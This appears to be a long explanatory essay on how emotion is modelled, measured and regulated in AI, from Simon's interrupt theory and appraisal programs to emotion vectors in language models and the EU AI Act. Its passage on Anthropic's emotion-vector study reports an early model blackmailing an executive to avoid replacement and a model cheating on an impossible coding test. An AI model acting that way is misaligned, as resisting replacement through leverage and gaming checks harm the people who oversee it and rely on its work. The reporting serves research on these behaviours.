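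The size of the gap seems to vary with the task. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book, and found that probes were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than any score based on the models' output probabilities. The probes' advantage averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for one model to 57 per cent for another. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced it in a thousand attempts.

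Internal evidence can also cast doubt on a model's own account of its thinking. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes of DeepSeek-R1's internal activity to predict which of four options it would eventually choose. On fairly easy general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the choice near the start of the written reasoning, while the model went on writing as if it were still working out the answer. On graduate-level science questions, the predictions started near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed. Written reasoning seems to be better evidence of how a model solves a problem when the model needs that reasoning to solve it.

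Looking inside a model can show how it groups problems without making it seem more or less capable than its score suggests. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles around ConceptARC's concepts, such as "inside and outside". The best model they tested got about 63 per cent of the grids right, but solved all ten versions of a puzzle less than 24 per cent of the time. The models' internal representations grouped puzzles by what the solver has to do to an object, such as recolour, remove or move it, even when the rules were otherwise very different. The models had formed general categories, but mostly not the ones the benchmark's designers had used to sort the puzzles.

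### In defence of behavioural tests

All of these studies needed behavioural evidence. Villuri and colleagues needed the model's answers to discover the problem, and they could also improve those answers without examining the model's internals. Putting four worked examples before the questions raised accuracy to about 81 per cent, the same as with the adjusted threshold. Boppana and colleagues checked their probes by stopping the model partway and making it answer. This test also showed that the model could often give its final answer early on the easier questions. In both cases, a better behavioural test would have corrected the first impression.

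Behaviour is also public, so anyone can put a question to a model and check the reply. Companies keep the weights of many of the strongest models secret, which usually leaves outsiders with only behaviour to study. Beger and colleagues, for example, could study o3 only through what it wrote. People, pigeons and programs can also all attempt the same task, while nobody knows how to compare a pattern of activity in a network with one in a pigeon's brain.

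Researchers can use such tests without accepting behaviourism as a doctrine about what psychology is or what minds are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this doctrine from behaviourism as an attitude, which demands behavioural evidence for any claim about a mind. It describes the attitude, which nearly every psychologist shares, as not very exciting. Similarly, a doctor can treat a child's temperature as evidence of an infection without thinking that the infection is the temperature reading. The attitude is even weaker than methodological behaviourism, since it lets researchers propose any hidden process that affects what the animal or machine does.

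Cherep and colleagues want more behavioural testing of AI, but of the kind used in animal research, where researchers change the situation to separate one explanation from another. Turner and Wasserman did this when they switched the categories their pigeons had learned. A researcher who suspected that Claude was sorting numbers could give the colours new codes and present the same puzzle again. Claude would give the same colour as before if it had found the middle, but often a different one if it had sorted the numbers.

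## Emotion as an interrupt, an appraisal or a reward

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that no program, existing or planned, shared three features of human thought. People's thinking grows and develops over their lives, it is closely tied to their feelings from the start, and it nearly always serves several motives at once. A woman helping her son with his homework, for example, may also be trying to stay patient and get dinner on the table.

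Researchers have since modelled emotion in machines as an interrupt that switches the machine from one goal to another, an appraisal of what an event means for the machine's goals, or a reward signal in learning. A machine could implement any of these without feeling anything.

### Simon's interrupt

Herbert Simon accepted Neisser's description and set out to answer the objections about feelings and motives. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) assumed that the brain is a serial processor, which does only a few things at a time, and that a hierarchy of goals controls it. Such a processor can serve many motives without emotion. It can put its goals in a queue, or judge each option by several criteria, as a chess program does when it searches for an attack that doesn't expose its own pieces. It also needs rules for when to stop. It might stop when it reaches the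 goal, when the result is good enough, when time runs out ("impatience") or when its methods have failed ("discouragement").

A queue of goals does not work when something urgent happens. Suppose a man is writing a letter and plans to tidy his desk afterwards, and a pan on the stove catches fire. If the fire joined the end of the queue, he would deal with it after the desk. Simon therefore added a process that monitors events while the main program runs and can interrupt the current goal. When the man smells smoke, this process suspends the letter and makes putting out the fire his goal, though he may return to the letter later. Simon connected much of what people call emotional behaviour with this interruption. Sudden events, bodily needs and memories, such as remembering that the front door was left open, can all trigger it.

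The theory implies that emotion should fade with skill. A novice cyclist breaks off a conversation at every wobble, whereas an experienced one has combined balancing and talking in a single program. Simon also applied the theory to the latent learning of Tolman's rats. In his view, reward and punishment determine which goals are active, and therefore what the animal attends to. He held that learning requires attention and knowledge of results, but not reward.

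Serial computers shaped this theory, as they did Simon's account of memorising. He had evidence from psychology that people can attend to only a few things at once, but he also argued that it was hard to see how a highly parallel system could behave coherently. That difficulty partly reflected the engineering of the 1960s. He still needed the watching process to run more or less in parallel with the main program, and he suggested that one processor could do this by switching rapidly between them, as time-sharing computers did. The theory doesn't depend on a serial brain, though, because even a person whose brain did everything in parallel would have only one pair of hands, and could not write a letter and smother a fire at the same time.

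Interruption and emotion do not always go together. A ringing telephone can interrupt someone without upsetting her, and Simon doubted that his theory covered the intense emotion people feel when listening to music. He largely set feelings aside, assuming that they result from bodily arousal. Interruption also doesn't explain why smoke causes fear but an insult causes anger.

### Modes and alarms

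Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, tried to explain such differences. They replaced Simon's serial processor with many modules that work at their own pace and exchange messages with content, such as "the train leaves at six". They proposed that emotions use an older, cruder signal that has no content and works more like a hormone, putting the whole system into one of a few modes and holding it there. If a woman watching television alone at home hears a door open, the signal makes her vigilant before she has worked out who it might be, and keeps her vigilant for a while. Oatley and Johnson-Laird tied each of five basic emotions to a point at which a plan's prospects change.

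| Emotion | What happens to the plan | What the person does next |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Its smaller goals succeed. | Continues, with adjustments |
| Sadness | It fails, or its goal disappears. | Does nothing, or looks for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens the person's safety. | Stops, watches and perhaps escapes |
| Anger | Something blocks it. | Tries harder, or attacks |
| Disgust | Something tastes foul. | Rejects it or withdraws |

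Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory explains why emotions differ and why a mood can outlast its cause. Disgust fits less well, because tasting sour milk is not really a turning point in a plan. They acknowledged that nobody could fully specify how the modules would behave without simulating them.

Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher argued in 1981 that any intelligent robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world would be capable of emotional states. It would need an alarm that could take control before slower reasoning finished. To work quickly, the alarm would have to be fairly crude, so it would sometimes disrupt sensible plans. Many readers took this to mean that intelligence requires emotion. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004), Sloman called them wishful thinkers, because emotion could be a by-product of mechanisms that intelligence needs without being needed itself, like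 the noise of a car's engine.

Sloman found a similar mistake in the work of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who had argued that emotions are necessary for intelligence because damage to the frontal lobes impairs both. Sloman objected that both might depend on the same mechanism. He also pointed out that grief or jealousy can last for years, mostly dormant, and return with a reminder or in a quiet moment. A brief interrupt cannot account for that, so he treated such emotions as lasting dispositions.

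### Appraising a dove

Appraisal theory holds that emotions arise when people evaluate events against their goals, expectations and ability to cope, so the same event can frighten one person and delight another. In 1988 Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published a version that programmers call the OCC model. In this model, hope is being pleased at the prospect of a desirable event, and fear is being displeased at the prospect of an undesirable one. If the feared event doesn't happen, fear gives way to relief. Definitions like these suited AI programs, which already stored goals and beliefs.

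*Computationally Modeling Human Emotion* describes EMA (short for "Emotion and Adaptation"), a working program that Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch built from appraisal theory. EMA keeps a record of an agent's beliefs, goals and plans, including how good or bad each outcome would be and how likely it is. It appraises every significant item in the record at once, based on those two values and on whether the event was predictable, who deserves credit or blame, and whether the agent can change the outcome.

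Their main example is an accident at a rehearsal in Los Angeles, where a camera recorded one actor's reaction when a dove flew in through a window. She raised her eyebrows, backed away and readied her umbrella to hit the bird. Then she saw that it was tangled in a colleague's hair and moved in to help, ending up with a handkerchief ready to wrap it in. She went from flight to fight to helping in about 2.6 seconds.

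With invented numbers, and with the strength of an emotion set at desirability times likelihood, a program could follow her like this:

1. The dove might hurt her. Injury has a desirability of −50 and seems 60 per cent likely, so her fear has a strength of 30.
2. She steps back and raises the umbrella. Injury now seems only 20 per cent likely, and her fear falls to 10.
3. She sees that the dove is in trouble. Harm to the bird has a desirability of −40 and a likelihood of 70 per cent, so fear for the dove, at 28, replaces fear for herself.
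4. She thinks of the handkerchief. A rescue is worth +40 and seems 80 per cent likely, which gives a hope of 32.

EMA also runs this process in reverse, which Marsella and Gratch call coping. If the agent has some control over the situation, EMA gives priority to acting on the world. If not, it changes the agent's own beliefs or goals, as when a student who cannot pass an exam decides that exams don't matter. But EMA places too few limits on such changes, so an agent can adopt a comforting belief without considering what else would have to be true. EMA also represents too little of other people's beliefs to model embarrassment.

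Critics of appraisal theory say that people react too quickly to have reasoned about anything. Marsella and Gratch reply that only building up the record can be slow, while appraising it is fast and automatic. This makes the theory consistent with the actor's raised eyebrows but harder to test, since any quick reaction can count as a quick appraisal. They concede that their interpretation of the dove recording is uncertain because they made it after the event. They have better evidence from a student's model of blame, which uses factors such as intent, foreknowledge and coercion. The model generated new situations and predicted how people would judge them, and people's answers were consistent with the predictions. This supports appraisal as a theory of blame more than as a theory of what happens in the first second of fright.

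### Fear as a learned signal

Behaviourists explained fear without referring to goals or beliefs. In 1920 John Watson and Rosalie Rayner showed a white rat to an infant they called Albert, who was about eleven months old and not afraid of it. When he reached for the rat, they struck a steel bar behind his head. After seven pairings of rat and noise, Albert cried and crawled away when he saw the rat without the noise, and he later reacted badly to a rabbit and a fur coat. The experiment is weak evidence because it tested one child and had no comparison group, but it showed how a behaviourist could study emotion as a learned response to a signal.

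In Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, fear and other emotions become quantities that a program can compute as it learns. Their survey covers 52 papers. One group of papers uses the temporal-difference error δ, the gap between a program's earlier prediction of reward and its better-informed one a step later:

$$ \text{joy} = \max(\delta, 0) \qquad \text{distress} = \max(-\delta, 0) $$

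Suppose a delivery robot expects 10 points from the rest of its round. If it finds a shortcut and now expects 14, its joy is 4. If it finds a corridor blocked and now expects 3, its distress is 7.

On this definition, a permanent rise in reward brings only temporary joy. If every step pays an extra amount c, all the robot's predictions eventually rise by c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The error then changes by

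$$ c + \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma} - \frac{c}{1-\gamma} = 0 $$

The robot gets used to higher rewards, much as people do. If a designer instead defined joy as the predicted reward itself, the robot's joy would stay higher permanently.

Hope and fear, in the same group of papers, are errors that the program anticipates by simulating what might happen next. If the robot estimates a 20 per cent chance that the lift will break down and reduce the robot's prediction from 10 to 0, the anticipated error is −10, and weighting it by its chance gives a fear of 2. This is almost the same calculation as multiplying desirability by likelihood in the dove example, although it began with conditioning and the dove example began with reasoning about goals. Anticipating an error also requires a model of the surroundings, so a model-free learner could be distressed by a breakdown but could not fear one in this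 sense.

Other researchers define fear differently, for instance as the worst value a program has ever recorded for a place. Under this definition, a robot that once had an accident in a room would still fear the room long after learning it was safe. Stevo Bozinovski went further in 1982 and treated emotion as the total reward a program expects from an action. Moerland and colleagues describe his program as a precursor of Watkins's Q-learning.

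Many of these programs learned faster, earned more reward or had fewer collisions than versions without emotions. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because researchers mostly tested their programs in small worlds they had designed themselves, and Moerland and colleagues found no test scenario that another group had reproduced. In two lines of work, the emotional program had an estimate of its distance from the goal that the ordinary program lacked, and this extra information might explain its advantage.

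Emotion labels can also imply more than a robot's behaviour shows. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that move more cautiously as their batteries run down and calls this "anxiety-like". A planner that simply took account of its battery would do the same. The word would be more useful if it predicted something further, such as that a robot with a low battery also startles more easily. Williams and colleagues (2015), by contrast, trained two units to adjust a robot's navigation and named them only afterwards. One responded to progress and control and made the robot go faster, so they called it "happy". The other responded to pain and novelty and slowed the robot down, so they called it "fear".

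People's own reports give some evidence of a link between prediction error and passing happiness. Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014) repeatedly asked people how happy they were during a gambling game. The players' answers depended on recent expectations and prediction errors rather than on their total winnings, and the pattern also held among more than 18,000 people who played on their phones. But a positive error is the same kind of number whether a man wins a bet, gets good news from his doctor or hears that a rival has failed. He would call these feelings delight, relief and perhaps guilty pleasure, and only a theory that includes what the event was about can distinguish them.

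### Bodies, brains and affectivism

None of these three jobs requires a body. But William James wrote in 1884, "Our feeling of [bodily] changes as they occur IS the emotion." On this view, a program without a heartbeat or anything like one has no emotions, however well it switches goals. *Foundations of Emotion* (Tappolet, 2025) gives the main objection, that fear of a bear is about the bear, not one's pulse. Simon mentioned experiments in which animals still behaved emotionally after losing most of the nerve connections between the brain and the system that controls arousal. James could have answered that such animals behave as if afraid without feeling fear.

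Constructionists, such as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, think the brain assembles each instance of an emotion from more general ingredients, and that no emotion has its own fixed pattern in the brain. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) cites a review of hundreds of brain-imaging studies that found no consistent, specific region for any emotion. This is a problem for a program that stores fear as a single variable, and perhaps for Oatley and Johnson-Laird's five modes. It is less of a problem for appraisal theory, in which different evaluations can lead to the same emotion.

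Some researchers now want to put affect, which includes emotions and moods, at the centre of explanations of thought and action. They call this affectivism, and Tappolet reports that they intend it to replace both behaviourism and cognitivism. Simon's paper shows that the computer model of mind allowed for emotion early on, but mostly as something that interrupts thinking. Affectivists give emotion the larger role of helping to determine what people think about in the first place.

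Sloman's complaint about the word "emotion" applies here too. Affectivism is trivially true if affect includes every goal and preference, because even the General Problem Solver had goals. If affect means only emotions such as fear and joy, the claim is more interesting but needs testing case by case. For example, fear may well explain why a girl avoids arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why she carries the 1 when she adds 47 and 38.

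### Emotion concepts in language models

Nobody designed an emotion mechanism for language models, but learning about emotions can help them predict text, since an angry customer and a satisfied one write different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) used descriptions of events by people who had also reported their emotions and appraisals. The researchers found patterns of activity inside a small model that corresponded to appraisals, such as whether the person had caused the event. When they strengthened the pattern for having caused the event, the emotion the model inferred shifted from sadness to guilt, as appraisal theory predicts. But the model was inferring someone else's emotion, which a reader can do without sharing it.

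In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model's representations of emotions affect its behaviour. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity on these stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. They called the result an emotion vector. The "afraid" vector became more active as the painkiller dose in a user's message rose to more dangerous levels, even though the rest of the message stayed the same.

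The vectors were arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. The main dimension correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity. Later tests on open models mostly confirmed the link with pleasantness. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations with pleasantness of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two small models, but the match with arousal depended on which model had written the stories. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, recovered both dimensions in Google's Gemma 2 27B, though arousal appeared only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions included. He also found a correlation with pleasantness of 0.48 in the numbers that represent individual words before the model processes them, so part of the arrangement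 reflects how people use emotion words, as Sofroniew and colleagues had expected.

Their more important evidence comes from changing the vectors. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about possible activities increased its preference for them, and adding the "hostile" vector reduced it. In another test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had damaging information about the executive responsible. It used blackmail in 22 per cent of cases. According to Goldenberg and Gross, strengthening the "desperate" vector and weakening the "calm" one raised this to 72 per cent, and doing the reverse cut it to zero.

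In another test, Claude had to write code that met an impossible time limit. The "desperate" vector grew more active with each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating and subsided once the cheat worked. This looks like Simon's discouragement, in which repeated failure leads a system to drop one approach and try another. Strengthening the vector made the model cheat more often, sometimes without any sign of desperation in what it wrote.

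Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions". Goldenberg and Gross think the name goes too far, first because the patterns are so consistent, whereas those in human brains vary. That comparison is not quite fair, because a vector averaged over 1,200 stories will look consistent even if the stories differ a good deal. Their stronger objection is that fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, whereas a language model goes through the same fixed steps for every word. But the weight that a model gives to each earlier word can change, so a "desperate" state could affect what the model attends to. Goldenberg and Gross are right that somebody would need to measure this and show that the change lasts. They don't insist on a body or conscious feeling, and they say they would accept such evidence as showing that a model had emotions.

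The evidence so far is mostly against lasting emotional states. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, including that of a character in a story Claude is writing. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a speaker's persistent emotional state, but it did not work well on ordinary text. The model may still be able to recover earlier emotions when they are needed by attending to earlier parts of the conversation.

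Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares the model to a method actor, whose idea of a character's emotions affects the performance, and says the findings don't show whether the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a system can represent fear without being afraid, since the fear may belong to a user or a fictional character. To show that an emotion belonged to the system itself, researchers would need to find states that track the system's own history and circumstances and that the human emotion concepts in its training text cannot fully explain.

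Anthropic made one observation that comes close. During a long coding session, the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noticed that it was using up its token budget, the amount of text it could still process. People don't have token budgets, but Claude could have learned this reaction from the many things they have written about running out of time and money.

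## Emotion as a label on a face, a voice or a text

Claude learned its emotion concepts mostly from unlabelled text. Engineers who want a machine to detect what a particular person is feeling have usually instead collected examples of faces, voices or writing, asked people to name the emotion in each one, and trained a program to give the same names.

The field takes its name from *Affective Computing*, a 1995 report by Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She imagined a computer piano teacher that watched the pupil and listened to the playing. If it detected frustration and many wrong notes, it would slow down and offer encouragement. If the pupil was pleased and doing well, it would set something harder.

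Picard used "recognizing emotions" as shorthand for measuring behaviour that probably goes with a hidden emotional state. "No one can read your mind (yet)," she wrote. Picard (2010) later recalled noticing an article about Manfred Clynes, an inventor who had built a machine that measured how people pressed on an immovable button. The presses showed characteristic patterns for joy, anger and reverence.

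One of the models she proposed assumes that the pupil is always in one of a few hidden states, and that the computer knows how likely each state is to follow another. With invented numbers, a pupil who was interested a moment ago and now speaks in a tense voice might produce this calculation:

| State | Chance before the computer hears the voice | Chance of a tense voice in this state | Product | Chance afterwards |
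|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 25% |
| Joy | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 15% |
| Distress | 20% | 60% | 0.12 | 60% |

The products add up to 0.2, and dividing each by 0.2 gives the last column. But to fill in the third column, somebody has to know how distressed pupils sound.

Picard pointed out that once a designer fixes the list of emotions, recognition becomes a supervised learning problem. She knew that psychologists disagreed about whether a few basic emotions exist, but a short list made the engineering easier. She also wanted each computer to learn from its own user and to consider the surroundings, since climbing stairs, like emotion, can speed up the heart.

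### From a recording to a score

Three years before Picard's report, psychologists and computer scientists had met to discuss automating the study of faces. Campolo, in *Labels and Emotions*, describes their report to the US National Science Foundation, which already contained most of the procedure that engineers still use:

1. They record a signal. A picture of a face 30 pixels wide and 30 high, for instance, becomes 900 numbers for brightness.
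2. People label it. If two labellers call a face angry and a third calls it confused, the dataset will usually record "angry".
3. Engineers train a network on the labelled pictures by backpropagation.
4. They test it on labelled pictures it has not seen and count how often it agrees.

The 1992 report illustrated this with a network that sorted faces into male and female. An engineer could check a doubtful label there by asking the person in the picture, but emotion labels are harder to check. If labellers call a man angry when he is frowning over a crossword, a program is marked right for "angry" and wrong for "concentrating".

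Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, say that researchers have confused three questions: what faces people make when they feel something, how well observers work out what those people feel, and how observers respond to a face's appearance, regardless of what the person feels. A program trained on observers' labels mainly learns how observers respond to appearance, but the piano teacher needs to know how well observers work out what someone feels. Many research photographs also show posed expressions, so the people in them may not have felt the emotion.

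Observers' labels can shift too. In one experiment, children and adults labelled faces that ranged from neutral to scowling as "calm" or "upset". Those who saw mostly scowling faces came to need a stronger scowl before they called a face upset. Someone who labels pictures of football crowds all day may therefore apply a different standard from someone who labels passport photographs.

### Where the labels came from

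The best-known short lists of emotions go back to the American psychologist Silvan Tomkins. In the 1960s he argued that people inherit a small number of distinct affects, each with its own "affect program", a structure deep in the brain that sends instructions to muscles and glands. William James had looked for emotion in the whole body, but Tomkins thought the face showed it most sensitively. He compared the face to the fingers, which move faster and more precisely than the arm.

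Paul Ekman tested this theory in experiments. For a 1969 study, he and his colleagues chose from 3,000 photographs some that they thought showed a single pure emotion. People in several countries, including the United States, Brazil, Japan and Papua New Guinea, then picked one of six labels for each photograph: happiness, surprise, fear, anger, sadness or disgust-contempt. They mostly picked the intended label, though agreement was lower in New Guinea, which the researchers attributed to language barriers and an unfamiliar task.

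As Campolo points out, engineers could turn this experiment almost directly into a task for a machine. The machine assigns one of six labels to each picture, and the researcher counts the matches.

Ekman also wanted to measure the face itself. In 1971 he and his colleagues decided which movements went with which emotion partly by looking in a mirror and at one another. By the end of the decade, he and Wallace Friesen had developed the Facial Action Coding System, which coders use to describe a face by 44 small movements, such as raising the inner eyebrows, without interpreting them. By Ekman's optimistic estimate, coding one minute of film took an hour, and coders needed about 100 hours of training. He therefore had good reason to want a machine that could do the coding.

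Tomkins opposed behaviourism and drew on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, so this line of research does not descend from behaviourism. He put an inherited program between a stimulus and a response, where a behaviourist would have looked for a link between the two. Campolo calls Tomkins's term for this program a computational metaphor.

The method resembles methodological behaviourism because it accepts only outward signs as evidence. But Picard inferred a hidden state from those signs, as Tolman had with his rats. The resemblance could have arisen without any behaviourist influence, since a camera cannot record feelings directly.

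Affective computing owes more to the information-processing view. Boehner, DePaula and colleagues (2007) argued in *How emotion is made and measured* that the field treats emotion as a kind of information, made up of discrete states inside a person. They preferred to see emotions as something people work out together. A woman who snaps at her husband may decide only after they have talked that she was hurt rather than angry. In that case, there was no label for a camera to detect when she snapped.

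Picard mentions a more surprising influence in the opposite direction. Paul Werbos, who developed an early form of backpropagation, wrote that he had been trying to express one of Freud's ideas in mathematics. Freud thought that when one thing causes another that a person cares about, some of the emotional energy flows back to the cause. This idea apparently helped Werbos think of backpropagation, although calculus explains why the method works.

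### How often faces match feelings

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on the faces people make in anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and on what observers infer from those faces. The review covered industrial and remote societies, children, and people blind from birth. The five reviewers included Stacy Marsella, who had helped to build the appraisal program EMA.

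Barrett and colleagues took their main figures from a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22 per cent of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35 per cent for individual emotions. The correlation between the expression and the emotion averaged 0.31. They concluded that people sometimes scowl when angry and smile when happy, more often than chance would predict, but that the link is only weakly reliable.

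They also asked about specificity, which means whether people scowl only when they are angry. Most studies had not reported how often an expression appeared without the emotion, which matters a great deal in practice. A man who is angry 5 per cent of the time might scowl in 22 per cent of his angry moments and in 5 per cent of the rest, when he is reading small print or has the sun in his eyes. In 1,000 moments, he would scowl about 11 times in anger and 48 times for other reasons. A program that took every scowl for anger would be right about 19 per cent of the scowls and would miss 39 of his 50 angry moments.

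Smiles have the same problem. In one study, experimenters promised preschool children a reward, then gave them something like broken sunglasses, beautifully wrapped. The children smiled and said thank you, but many slumped and kept their eyes down.

The 22 per cent figure is uncertain because the studies had to rely on what people said they felt or on what the researchers expected them to feel. Heart rate and sweating identify particular emotions no more reliably than brain scans do. If some participants who watched a sad film were merely bored, the true link between sadness and frowning could be stronger than the measured one. Engineers who want something better than a label to train on face the same lack of a reliable measure.

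Barrett and colleagues also found that the strongest support for matching faces with emotions came from experiments like Ekman's, in which people choose from a short list. With this design, people can agree even on made-up expressions for invented emotions, presumably because they can rule out the answers that fit worse. High agreement in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that a face naturally expresses the chosen emotion.

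Programs could measure facial movements much better than they could infer emotions. By 2019 the best programs agreed with expert coders more than 90 per cent of the time on clear, posed pictures taken from the front. In a large competition using everyday pictures, accuracy fell below 83 per cent. Cameras and software have improved since then, but even a perfect record of a scowl would not show why the person was scowling.

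### What defenders of basic emotions reply

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) later found an average effect of only 0.13 in studies that measured complete expressions, and concluded there was no meaningful link. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same analysis. They said its reported effects were up to 1.5 times the average in social psychology. They also objected to some exclusions, such as leaving studies of amusement out of the main results for happiness.

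Both sides have a point because they apply different standards. A correlation can be large for social psychology and still be a poor basis for judging one person. Taller people tend to weigh more, for example, but a doctor wouldn't set a patient's dose by guessing their weight from their height.

Defenders also have explanations for missing expressions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* lists several, including cultural rules about what to show, people's efforts to control their feelings, and measurement error. The children with the broken sunglasses show that such influences are real. But unless the theory predicts when a scowl will be missing, its defenders can explain away almost any result.

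A more substantial reply is that a still face shows only part of how people express emotion. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also count gaze, voice, touch and movements of the head and body as signals. This makes basic emotion theory more plausible, but it does not help a company that sells software to read emotions from single photographs.

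Alan Cowen and colleagues looked at the situation as well as the face, using neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries (abstract reproduced in Bownds 2020, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*). They found that certain expressions went with certain kinds of occasion, such as weddings or sports events, and that these associations were about 70 per cent the same across 12 world regions. This is good evidence against the idea that expressions are arbitrary local customs. But the networks learned their categories from people's judgements of faces, and the researchers did not ask the people in the videos how they felt.

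*Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* (2025) argues for collecting several signals at once in everyday life. Such data would let a program learn that a scowl with a raised voice means something different from a scowl over a crossword. The researchers would still have to decide whose account of the person's feelings to accept.

### The theory and the proxy

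*The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems* (Stark and Hoey, 2019) sorts emotion recognition systems by the data they collect. A later version, described in *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems (Research Summary)* (Royer, 2021), also sets out the theories behind such systems. Some theories treat an emotion as a feeling, some as an evaluation of events (as in appraisal models), and some as a motive that drives behaviour. Stark and Hoey place Tomkins and Ekman in the last group. The data, which they call proxies, include faces, skin conductance, tone of voice, words and emojis.

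Microsoft's Emotion API, a service that other companies could build into their own software, shows why the distinction is useful. Its proxy was an image of a face, and its output was a set of confidence scores for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and a neutral state. Microsoft stated the theory in its description, which Barrett and colleagues quote: these emotions were "understood to be cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

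A better camera would have captured facial expressions more accurately, but it would not have made the theory behind the service any more correct. If emotions are evaluations, the service lacked the most important information, because a picture of a woman's face does not show what she wanted or what had just happened to her. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature, partly because experts did not agree on what emotions are or how to infer them from faces.

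Designers can also use a proxy without claiming anything about inner states. Facebook's reaction icons record the response a user chose to display, and someone who clicks the laughing face may not have laughed. Stark and Hoey worry about what happens when organisations forget this difference. If a call centre scores its staff on how cheerful they sound, they will learn to sound cheerful, and their scores will rise whether or not they enjoy the work.

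### How researchers test current models

Newer datasets have more signals and more categories, but many still depend on observers. MELD, a 2019 dataset for programs that combine video, sound and text, consists of about 13,000 remarks from the television series *Friends*. Three people labelled each remark with one of Ekman's six emotions or as neutral, and the majority decided. The characters are fictional, so the labels can only record how viewers understood the scene. The labellers agreed only moderately, which also limits what a program's high score can show.

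GoEmotions, which Google researchers released in 2020, contains 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with emotions from a list of 27, or as neutral. A reader labelling a comment like "Great, another delay" has to guess whether the writer was annoyed, amused or pleased. Mohammad (2021), in a list of fifty ethical considerations for emotion recognition, warns that assumptions of this kind are hidden in how researchers frame the task, choose the data and score the results.

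Researchers also give language models questions about emotional situations. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five emotional intelligence tests written for people. The models averaged 81 per cent, against 56 per cent for the people in the original studies. The right answers come from appraisal theory in one test and from experts in others, rather than simply from what most people answered. A high score shows that a model can give the answers that theorists and experts would give about a described situation, which is useful in a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence that the model can tell how a real user feels.

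Most of these tests therefore still score a program by its agreement with a label, whether the label comes from a theory, an expert or a crowd. The event descriptions that Tak and colleagues used are better in one respect, because the people who wrote them reported their own emotions. Researchers could avoid emotion labels by testing whether a program's judgements help. For example, they could score a program that teaches piano by how many of its pupils are still playing a year later.

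### What European law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites their limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the three shortcomings Barrett and colleagues had listed. The European Commission said it would begin enforcing the Act's prohibitions on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

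Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Since August 2026, organisations that use it have had to tell the people exposed to it. The heavier duties for high-risk systems were due then too, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027. The delay also applies to hiring software, although The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) still gave the earlier date a month after the change. The delay does not affect the ban on inferring emotions at work, which the Commission interprets as protecting job applicants too.

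The Commission's guidelines apply the ban only to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces, voices and ways of typing. A call centre may not use software to detect anger in its employees' voices, but it may use the same software on its customers. The ban doesn't stop an employer from using software to look for anger in the wording of employees' emails, though data protection law still applies.
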